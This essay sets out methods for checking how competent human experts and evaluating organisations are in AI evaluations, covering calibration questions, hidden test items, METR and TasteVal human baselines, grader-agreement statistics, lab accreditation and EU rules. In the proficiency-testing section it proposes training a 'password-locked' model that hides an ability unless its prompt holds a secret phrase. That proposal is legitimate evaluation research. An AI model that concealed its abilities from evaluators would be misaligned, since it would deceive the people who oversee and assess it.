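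Cooke does not think that rewarding honesty makes the Brier score a good way to rate experts, because honesty is different from quality. He gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of heads at 50% on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

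In a simplified version of another of his examples, two weather forecasters each give a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly 40% of the 40% days and 60% of the 60% days. For the second, it never rains on the 40% days and always rains on the 60% days. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than the poorly calibrated second forecaster's 0.16.

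Cooke would not want anyone to base decisions on the second forecaster's percentages, which is reasonable if people must take them at face value. But the second forecaster is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, and anyone who knew that record could read "60%" as "rain". An evaluator choosing which answers in a key to recheck would prefer an expert like that. An evaluator deciding whether a 2% risk is acceptable needs an expert like the first forecaster, because the decision depends on the number itself.

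### The four-step question in AI risk studies

Researchers who estimate the risks of AI often use a different kind of interval question, which comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts first study the material and make estimates on their own, with written reasons. They then discuss the points on which they disagree most and revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the results.

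In the IDEA format, the expert gives four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally the probability that the truth lies in that range. In the classical model, the tester fixes the probabilities and the expert gives values to match. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the IDEA format because it reduces biases that distort experts' confidence.

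An expert's ranges are easy to check when the answers are known. If the expert gives ten ranges and is 80% confident in each, about eight should contain the true value. But a well-designed question is not evidence that the person answering it is competent.

For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without an AI model, and asked how that chance would change if the group had a model that could solve a particular hacking exercise. The researchers invited 20 people for their expertise in cybersecurity and AI, and seven answered all the questions. Their description of the method does not mention calibration questions.

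The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misinterpreted the question. A few practice questions in the same format, with known answers, might have exposed the misunderstanding before the experts gave their estimates. Scores on a longer set of such questions would have given readers some reason to trust one estimate over another.

Time is probably one reason such studies leave out calibration questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* needs every expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, for a single ransomware scenario. Adding 15 calibration questions would give each expert 30% more questions to answer.

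Some researchers hope to save time by asking language models to act as experts, but that makes checking more important. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate. Comparing them with human experts' estimates would not establish their accuracy, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another.

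### Known answers hidden among ordinary work

A formal test shows what people can do when they know they are being tested. To find out how carefully they ordinarily work, an evaluator can mix items with known answers into their real work without identifying those items.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in research reports written by AI. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. The researchers made the false items by taking sentences from the reports and adding errors that AI models often make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping an important qualification. For the true items, they picked narrow claims with a clear citation, and a language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each claim. The specialists knew that the work included hidden tests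 and that their full pay depended on passing. Without help, they judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly.

Planting errors partly answers the complaint that only a leading specialist can write a test for specialists. Huang and colleagues needed only to confirm that their change had made a sentence false, which takes much less knowledge than deciding whether an unfamiliar claim is true. About a month after the work ended, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden items and explained how they had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers, though people who have just heard how an error was planted are more likely to agree that it is there.

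The mix of true and false items also affects a checker's score. *DeepFact* had four false items for every true one, so a checker who rejected everything would have been right 80% of the time. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting both the share of planted errors that a checker caught and the share of sound claims that the checker wrongly rejected. Scores are also imprecise when there are few items. With 30 hidden items, a checker whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.

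Evaluators often use hidden checks on crowd workers but not on experts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which tests how well models understand whole books, used both crowd workers and experts. Questions with predetermined answers made up 5–10% of the crowd workers' items, and the researchers rejected any submission with a wrong answer to one. The paper mentions no such check for its three experts, who were postgraduate students. They were probably more careful than the crowd workers, but their mistakes would have done more damage because they validated the main parts of the automated system.

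Another way to screen raters is to remove those who disagree with their colleagues. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (Guo, Ji and colleagues, 2025) excluded raters whose scores correlated below 0.4 with those of other raters. This can catch people who click at random, but it would also remove someone who noticed a fault that everyone else had missed. Testing raters with planted errors avoids this problem because the correct answer does not depend on what other raters think.

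### Entry tests for AI evaluators

Some organisations already test experts before they work on an evaluation. ByteDance Seed's *XpertBench* (2026) is a set of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. Candidates for the project first sat an examination in their own subject. They then did a trial task under the real project's instructions, and at least one senior specialist reviewed it. The reviewers rejected weak work or sent it back for revision, and the organisers excluded people who showed too little skill or consistency.

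The two stages complement each other, since a lawyer may know the law well and still write an unclear question. *XpertBench* reports that all the experts had at least three years of practical experience, about 61% came from leading Chinese universities, and the group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. But it gives no pass mark for the examination and does not say how many candidates failed, so readers cannot tell how much the examination added to these credentials. It probably added little if 2% failed, but a 60% failure rate would be a warning to anyone who hires on credentials alone.

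In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of entry test. Their company, Forum AI, recruits experts to set the standards that automated graders apply, beginning with how AI models report the news. Every candidate works through some cases the company has already scored and others that are deliberately ambiguous. The company judges candidates on how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not on whether their answers match its own.

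Goldfarb and colleagues also give no pass mark or failure rate for candidates. They do publish targets for later stages, including a minimum level of agreement between experts who apply the finished standards. Without similar figures for the entry test, an outsider cannot tell how hard it is to pass.

Publishing a pass mark is not difficult. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, compared candidates' work with reference answers and required a match of at least 0.7. An evaluator could also report how many people took the test and how many passed, since neither number would reveal anything about the questions.

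### Fair questions in hazardous fields

Good calibration questions closely resemble the target questions and require experts to reason their way to an estimate. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on these than anyone else, and their results do not predict how well they will do in their own field.

Hanea and Nane sort test questions by subject and timing. The best questions concern a result in exactly the right field that nobody has yet, such as a figure in an official report due next month. A question about an existing result in the right field is reasonably good if the expert has not seen the result, and so is a forecast in a neighbouring field. They regard existing results from a neighbouring field as a last resort.

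Even in fields such as virology and chemical weapons, a calibration question can ask for a quantity instead of how to do something harmful. For example, it can ask how many people in a study completed a harmless laboratory procedure, and the answer would be useless to an attacker.

Hanea and Nane describe two techniques that could help. One is to base questions on confidential data, such as unpublished reports of *Salmonella* outbreaks. A government AI institute with access to unpublished trials could test biosecurity experts this way and release only their scores. The other is to ask about a close relative of the real subject. Researchers who wanted to know how a parasite would affect a new species of oyster had no data on that combination, so they tested their experts on other pairs of parasites and oysters. A tester could similarly ask virologists about a harmless relative of a dangerous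 virus.

The disadvantage is that, in Hanea and Nane's view, nobody yet knows how well experts can apply their knowledge to a neighbouring subject. A virologist who has worked with the harmless virus for years might do better on the test than a colleague who knows the dangerous one. Questions further from the dangerous subject are safer, but testers learn less from them about the skill they need to assess.

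Writing the questions also reduces the number of experts available for the study. Hanea and Nane advise testers to consult one or two specialists while drafting calibration questions, and those specialists cannot take part in the study because they have seen the answers. Several evaluators could reduce this burden by sharing one bank of secret questions, provided they replaced any question an expert had already seen. If the answers already exist, someone also needs to supervise the test so that experts cannot look them up.

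Suitable data may become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect it to be increasingly difficult to learn how cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks go without AI, because attackers will use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Experts' estimates of how much a model helps would then lack a reliable baseline. Jackson and colleagues suggest that uplift trials with recruited participants may be the only way to get one. The results would also make good calibration questions if testers asked experts to estimate them before publication.

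### Knowing facts and judging answers

The most serious objection to this kind of testing is that it may measure the wrong skill. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs both knowledge of the subject and "evaluative judgment", by which they mean the ability to reason under uncertainty, to separate evidence from interpretation, and to notice when an answer that looks adequate depends on a hidden assumption. An expert could do well on a factual exam and still be poor at all of these.

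The objection is fair against a simple quiz but much weaker against the classical model. Hanea and Nane insist that calibration questions should make experts weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target questions do, rather than test their memory. An expert who has never seen the answer has to judge which evidence matters and how much to trust it.

Even so, a chemist who estimates quantities well might not notice a missing step in a plan. Hanea and Nane say there is no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how pairs of quantities were related. Hanea and Nane therefore want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions.

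A test for graders should therefore consist of answers to grade. An evaluator could take sound plans for harmless experiments, remove a control from one, change a quantity tenfold in another, and leave the rest unchanged. Candidates would have to find the flaws without faulting the sound plans, a task that requires judgment but still has a right answer.

The ratings from Anthropic's chemists are harder to test, because nobody can produce a conversation in which a model is known to have helped exactly as much as a knowledgeable specialist would. The nearest substitute might be records from a completed uplift trial on a harmless task. Experts could read what the model told each participant and predict who succeeded. If an expert could not do that, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about what a well-funded team of attackers could achieve.

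Some judgments, such as whether a news summary is neutral or which biology questions a model should refuse, have no known answers because they depend partly on values. Forum AI's use of pre-scored cases does not solve this problem, since somebody had to score the cases first. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards. A candidate who does well on such cases has shown that they can apply the panel's standards, but the test cannot show whether those standards are right.

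## The case for judging experts by how they perform on the evaluation task

Some evaluators think the best evidence of an expert's skill is the work the expert does on the evaluation itself. A calibration question can only resemble that work, and nobody can be sure how closely. Scoring the real task avoids this problem. The evaluator's main job is then to create conditions in which competent people can do well, and to judge their competence from the results.

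Judging experts by their performance is easiest when a computer can score the result, such as by testing whether a program runs correctly. But even then, a low score can result from either weak experts or a hard task. Evaluators can make the cause clearer by choosing people who know the material, paying them to try hard, and giving several of them the same task.

### Giving experts a fair chance

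Matching people to tasks probably matters most. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had two groups of programmers fix problems in code that METR used for its own research. Programmers who maintained the code fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor needed 81. Over four comparisons, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors often had to look up tools and techniques that the maintainers already knew.

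The maintainers also scored fixes to the code more consistently. Their scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Four comparisons of speed are too few to establish how large the speed gap is, but they suggest that familiarity with the particular material can matter more than general skill.

The faster group is not always the right baseline. Like the contractors, a model starts out unfamiliar with the code, and the contractors' times predicted its success better than the maintainers' times did. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could replace the maintainers should compare it with the maintainers.

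Pay affects how hard people try. METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. METR judged applicants on a sample task and did not require credentials. Contractors earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other people. This encouraged effort on tasks that were going well, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task with a better chance of a bonus.

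People and models should also have the same time and tools. Even then, a task can require a skill that the evaluator did not mean to measure, as *ABC-Bench* may have done with programming. One solution is to give every participant the same programmer.

### An average expert or the best of several

The way an evaluator summarises human results can change the baseline as much as the choice of people. If each expert has a 40% chance of completing a task, the average gives a baseline of 40%. If two experts try each task and the evaluator counts it as solved when either succeeds, the baseline rises to 64%, because the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With three experts it is 78%. A model that solves 60% of the tasks would score 20 points above the average expert but 4 points below the two-expert baseline.

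That calculation assumes experts succeed or fail independently. Often they won't, since if one specialist fails a task, the next is likely to fail it too. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. The average is still 40%, but extra attempts help much less.

| Experts per task | Best attempt, 40% chance on every task | Best attempt, 80% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest |
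|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |

Evaluators have a good reason to use the best expert attempt. A poor attempt may reflect boredom or a misread instruction, and including it in an average makes the model look better than it is. But the best score also partly reflects luck. If three equally skilled experts' scores are normally distributed around the same average, the highest will typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above it. Evaluators who publish every attempt let readers calculate both the best score and the average.

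### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the best attempt in an unusually thorough human baseline. The test, published in October 2026, measures how well models plan AI research. A model gets a research problem, proposes an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within a total of 120 hours. The eight problems cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

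A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. Human participants direct the same Coder under the same limits, so slow programming does little to hurt a good researcher's performance.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. The participants had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review. They had only a general summary of the problem at that stage, which limited how much they could work on a solution in advance. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

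The main result is a "compute multiplier", which compares how much computing time the experts and a model need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its advantage in final scores was smaller. It improved on a deliberately naive solution by 14% more than the best experts did.

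The model's figure is an average over six runs per task, while the human figure is the best of an average of three attempts per task. This comparison favours the humans, so the model's win is more convincing than a win over the average participant would be. However, the confidence interval does not account for which experts happened to take part, because Jaffe and Sherburn held the human results fixed when they calculated it. One more very strong participant on a few tasks could have lowered the multiplier.

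The participants may also have needed more practice with the set-up. A monitoring program rejected proposals that were too vague or that told the Coder how to write the code. It rejected 5.6 proposals per run from the best human participants and 0.5 per run from Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the human rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Across all human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Jaffe and Sherburn do not see the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held people back, because a rejected proposal used no computing time. But rejected proposals did use the participants' working time, and a practice task would have been an easy precaution.

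Records of how participants worked show skills that their final scores miss. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Although the experts and Opus 5.5 had equal computing time, an average attempt cost $9,123 for an expert and $282 for the model, so one expert attempt cost as much as about 32 model attempts. At that rate, the 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000, which helps explain why baselines like this are rare.

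### How METR times people

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes humans to complete. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so errors in the human times carry over to the results for models.

The contractors who supply these times are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

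METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures are poor evidence of how hard a task is for a model, because the contractor lacked the right expertise, got bored or had to stop. They admit that leaving out failures can make tasks look too short, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Suppose three people would need 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR would record 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, but the geometric mean of all three is 8 hours.

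*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises a similar concern. Contractors could drop tasks that were going badly, and most attempts ended by the eight-hour mark.

If METR counted human failures the same way it counts models' failures, the contractors' own time horizon would be only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the bonuses encouraged people to give up.

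The choice can change the results enormously. Another approach defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate crosses the human rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that figure for Claude Opus 4.5 but does not take it literally, and concludes that METR needs better human baselines. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give 35.9 minutes.

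Trends over time are less sensitive to such choices. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking account of failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all the human times by the same proportion shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion and does not change the growth rate. The error would not be uniform if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

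### What METR's revisions changed

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the human times for 26 of them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. It therefore had the least human evidence for the long tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models.

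Two months later, METR published an analysis of the errors in these times, which found that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A two-hour task could easily be recorded as 40 minutes or six hours. METR thinks the lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

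The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks taking two minutes. This may be partly because people spend much of their time on short tasks getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

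METR published its latest revision in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these test abilities that a timed programming exercise misses, but the results depend on the scorers' skill.

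### Undisclosed help from AI

A human baseline is misleading if participants secretly use AI. Suppose experts working alone would answer 40% of questions correctly and a model 70%. If the experts copy the model's answer to a random quarter of the questions, their score rises to 47.5%, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. In METR's measurements, AI help would shorten the recorded human times used to measure task length, so the models' time horizons would be too low.

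METR records contractors' screens and audio and has people review the recordings. Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts that broke the rules on AI tools. They allowed those tools on a small set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, and warn that the human scores there may be too high as a result. Jaffe and Sherburn let participants use the Coder but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median participant worked for 67 hours, which is a long time to enforce that rule.

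A screen recording does not show whether a participant used a phone or a second computer. An evaluator could supervise a random sample of attempts in person and compare them with the rest. The evaluator could also ask participants afterwards why they made particular choices, which someone who had copied the work would find hard to explain.

Banning AI causes a different problem once people depend on it. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that programmers who are used to AI are now slower without it than programmers were before AI tools existed. Its hypothetical example is a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. A baseline from these programmers would make the task look longer and the model more capable, even if the model had not changed.

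METR has already had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. For its study of how AI affects developers' productivity, it paid 57 programmers $50 an hour. In a survey the essay quotes, 30–50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the study's design because of how developers and tasks were dropping out. Evaluators who face the same problem could report separate baselines for experts working alone and experts using their usual tools.

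### Measuring graders without an answer key

Performance is harder to judge when experts grade open-ended work and there is no answer key, though the pattern of grades still contains some information. STREAM asks developers to report how much graders agree, but a simple percentage can be misleading because graders sometimes agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two graders:

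κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84. By chance they would both pass 81% of the answers and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11, which is close to the 0 expected by chance. If each had passed half the answers, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

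The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio can assess a single grader by dividing how much their scores differ between cases by how much their scores vary on repeats of the same case. Suppose Ella scores three plans, each out of 10, and later scores them again without knowing they are repeats. She gives the first plan 2 and 3, the second 6 and 5, and the third 8 and 9. Finn gives the same plans 4 and 6, 7 and 5, and 3 and 5.

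To measure discrimination, the evaluator takes the variance of the three average scores and multiplies it by the number of times the grader scored each plan. That gives 18 for Ella and 2 for Finn. Inconsistency is the average variance between repeated scores of the same plan, which is 0.5 for Ella and 2 for Finn. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives a ratio of 36 for Ella and 1 for Finn. Random scoring would also produce a ratio of about 1. A low ratio is good evidence of a weak grader, but a grader who gave longer plans higher scores could get a ratio as high as Ella's.

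### Weighting graders by their estimated accuracy

The Dawid-Skene model estimates each grader's accuracy and gives more weight to grades from the more accurate graders. Suppose two graders who are each right 60% of the time pass an answer, and a third who is right 90% of the time fails it. Before seeing the grades, the evaluator thinks the answer is equally likely to be good or bad.

If the answer is good, the chance of this pattern is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.036. If it is bad, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.144. If good and bad answers are equally common, the probability that this one deserves a pass is therefore 0.036/(0.036 + 0.144), or 20%, even though two of the three graders passed it. If 80% of all answers were good, the same grades would put the probability at 50%.

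The evaluator usually doesn't know the graders' accuracies in advance, so a computer estimates them from the grades. It typically starts by assuming the majority verdict on each answer is correct and checking how often each grader agrees with it. It then uses these accuracy estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good, updates the accuracies from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In the full model, each grader has separate error rates for good and bad answers.

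A simpler calculation for three graders shows how this is possible. It assumes that each grader is better than chance, equally accurate on good and bad answers, and makes mistakes independently of the others. For any two graders, twice their agreement rate minus 1 then equals the product of their values of (2 × accuracy − 1). The two weak graders in the example would agree with each other on 52% of answers, and each would agree with the strong grader on 58%. These rates give products of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. The square of the strong grader's (2 × accuracy − 1) is 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, or 0.64, so the evaluator can work out that its accuracy is 90% without knowing any of the correct answers.

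Judging experts this way takes a lot of grades. With 100 answers, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the evaluator could not reliably tell 52% from 58%. A panel of three experts who each grade a few dozen plans will rarely provide enough data.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because extra data do not fix them. Suppose the two weak graders secretly copy every grade from the same AI model, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on every answer, and each still agrees with the strong grader on 58%. The same calculation puts the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the strong grader's at 58%. Shared training could produce a similar result without cheating.

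Evaluators can use a related method to look for faults in an existing answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics that can flag questions that high-scoring models tend to get wrong and weaker models tend to get right. On a set of mathematics problems with known faults, these statistics found the faulty questions much better than Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups of raters. Across nine tests, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. But the method will miss a mistake in the answer key if the strongest models make the same mistake.

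An evaluator can guard against shared errors by choosing graders with different training and making them work separately. Hidden test items, like those in *DeepFact*, check for these errors more directly. If two graders always agree but get 40% of those items wrong, the evaluator knows not to trust their agreement on the rest.

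## The case for qualifying the evaluating organisation

The quality of an AI evaluation depends on engineers and managers as well as on the experts who write questions and grade answers. Some people therefore want an outside body to judge the whole organisation, including its staff, methods, quality control and independence from the developer.

Good procedures can make up for a lot of individual weakness. Suppose a writer gets 20% of the answers in an answer key wrong, and two reviewers each catch 60% of the mistakes that reach them. After the first review 8% of the answers are still wrong, and after the second 3.2% are. A writer who makes half as many mistakes but has no reviewers leaves 10% wrong. The second reviewer will probably catch less than 60%, because the mistakes the first one missed are likely to be the hard ones. But even if the second reviewer catches only 20%, 6.4% of the answers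 end up wrong, which is still fewer than the stronger writer leaves without review.

Some faults are also beyond any individual expert's control. For example, the three chemistry ratings of Mythos 5.1 were not comparable because each chemist rated their own scenarios, and more skilled chemists would not have fixed this.

Independence matters because a skilled team that softens its findings is of little use to readers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts part of this argument. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise, though only "where appropriate".

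### How laboratories earn accreditation

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials have a well-established way to show they are competent. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for them, and an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks whether they meet them. The body's assessors interview staff, watch them carry out tests and trace individual results back through the records. The assessors return at intervals, and the body can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

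Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to identify bacteria. An equivalent system for AI might accredit an organisation to test models for hacking ability but not to judge biological risk.

The standard has no AI edition, but many of its requirements have a fairly obvious counterpart.

| Requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 | In a water laboratory | Possible counterpart in AI evaluation |
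|---|---|---|
| Competent staff | A supervisor watches new analysts before authorising them to work alone | Graders mark answers with planted errors before and during the work |
| Valid methods | Analysts add a known amount of lead to clean water and check that the method finds it | Testers run a scoring program on designs they know to be good or bad |
| Stated uncertainty | The report gives a margin of error when it affects how readers use the result | The report shows how much scores vary between graders, prompts and repeated runs |
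| Comparison with other laboratories | Several laboratories measure identical samples | Several organisations test the same version of a model |
| Impartiality | The laboratory guards against commercial pressure on its results | No payment depends on the findings |

The comparison with other laboratories usually takes the form of a proficiency test. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and scores each result with the formula

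*z* = (*x* − *X*)/σ

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is normally acceptable, and one of 3 or more in either direction calls for action. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 11.5 scores 1.5 and passes. One that reports 13.2 scores 3.2 and has to find out what went wrong.

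ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in proficiency tests or similar comparisons only where these are available and appropriate. Accreditation therefore doesn't guarantee that a laboratory has passed a proficiency test for every method it uses. A laboratory that recognises a sample as a test may give it to its best analyst, so test organisers learn more if they can disguise the sample as ordinary work.

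### Correct procedures and correct results

Most of an accreditation visit concerns how a laboratory works, while a proficiency test shows whether the laboratory gets the right answers. An auditor who looked only at procedures would miss a mistake in an AI evaluator's answer key, even if the evaluator trained its graders, had two people mark every answer and kept perfect records.

Checking an organisation's procedures is still worthwhile because it can reveal that graders knew which answers came from the model, or that the organisation did not record which model version it tested. A proficiency test covers a small sample of the organisation's work, and good procedures are a reason to expect similar quality in the rest.

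Proficiency tests are harder to run for AI because nobody knows the most a model can do. Suppose five organisations test the same model on the same tasks and report success rates of 31%, 33%, 34%, 36% and 58%. If the organiser takes the median of 34% as the accepted value and sets σ at 5 points, the last organisation scores 4.8 and fails. Yet it may be the only one that gave the model suitable tools and instructions. Weak testing methods tend to understate what a model can do, so the outlier could be the most accurate result.

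An AI institute could avoid this problem by training a model to hide a known ability. Such a "password-locked" model performs well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The institute would know what the model can do with the phrase, and evaluators would have to discover the ability without it. Finding a deliberately hidden ability may not require quite the same skill as getting the best out of an ordinary model, but the test would have a right answer. Testing graders is easier, because an institute can send every organisation the same plans with planted errors.

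Governments have started to agree on evaluation methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable and better draw out a model's abilities. Common methods would make proficiency tests easier to interpret, because organisers could rule out some differences in settings and scoring rules.

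Even an excellent evaluator's results go out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs when the model's version or settings change, or by chance. Certifying the evaluator therefore cannot replace testing the model repeatedly.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to do their own testing and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models too.

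The Code requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the particular risk, as well as technical skill and experience in testing models. They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect confidential business information. For evaluation teams in general, the Code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of applied experience. The Code does not require evidence that people with these credentials give accurate answers.

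Under the Code, a developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is practical when specialists are scarce, but how often it applies depends heavily on how "qualified" is defined, and a strict definition could leave some models with no outside evaluation.

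The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, is trying to define what makes an external evaluator qualified. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on July 15, 2026, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21. The Office aims to develop at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The Commission wants evaluators to know the field, be skilled in assessing systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

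The participants' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its current position may change.

It matters a great deal whether the qualification score is based on past projects or on proficiency test results. A list of projects shows experience, but an organisation could have made the same mistake in every one. The EU already has some experience of reviewing the work itself. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed third-party assessments at a Commission workshop. Peer reviewers can spot a poor method, but they usually cannot confirm a result without running the test again.

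The AI Office has not settled who should grade evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites people to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. It asks whether public tiers of qualification would help, whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, and how to count confidential work. An organisation's most relevant experience may be on a project it cannot discuss, and a grader who cannot see that work has to take it on trust or ignore it.

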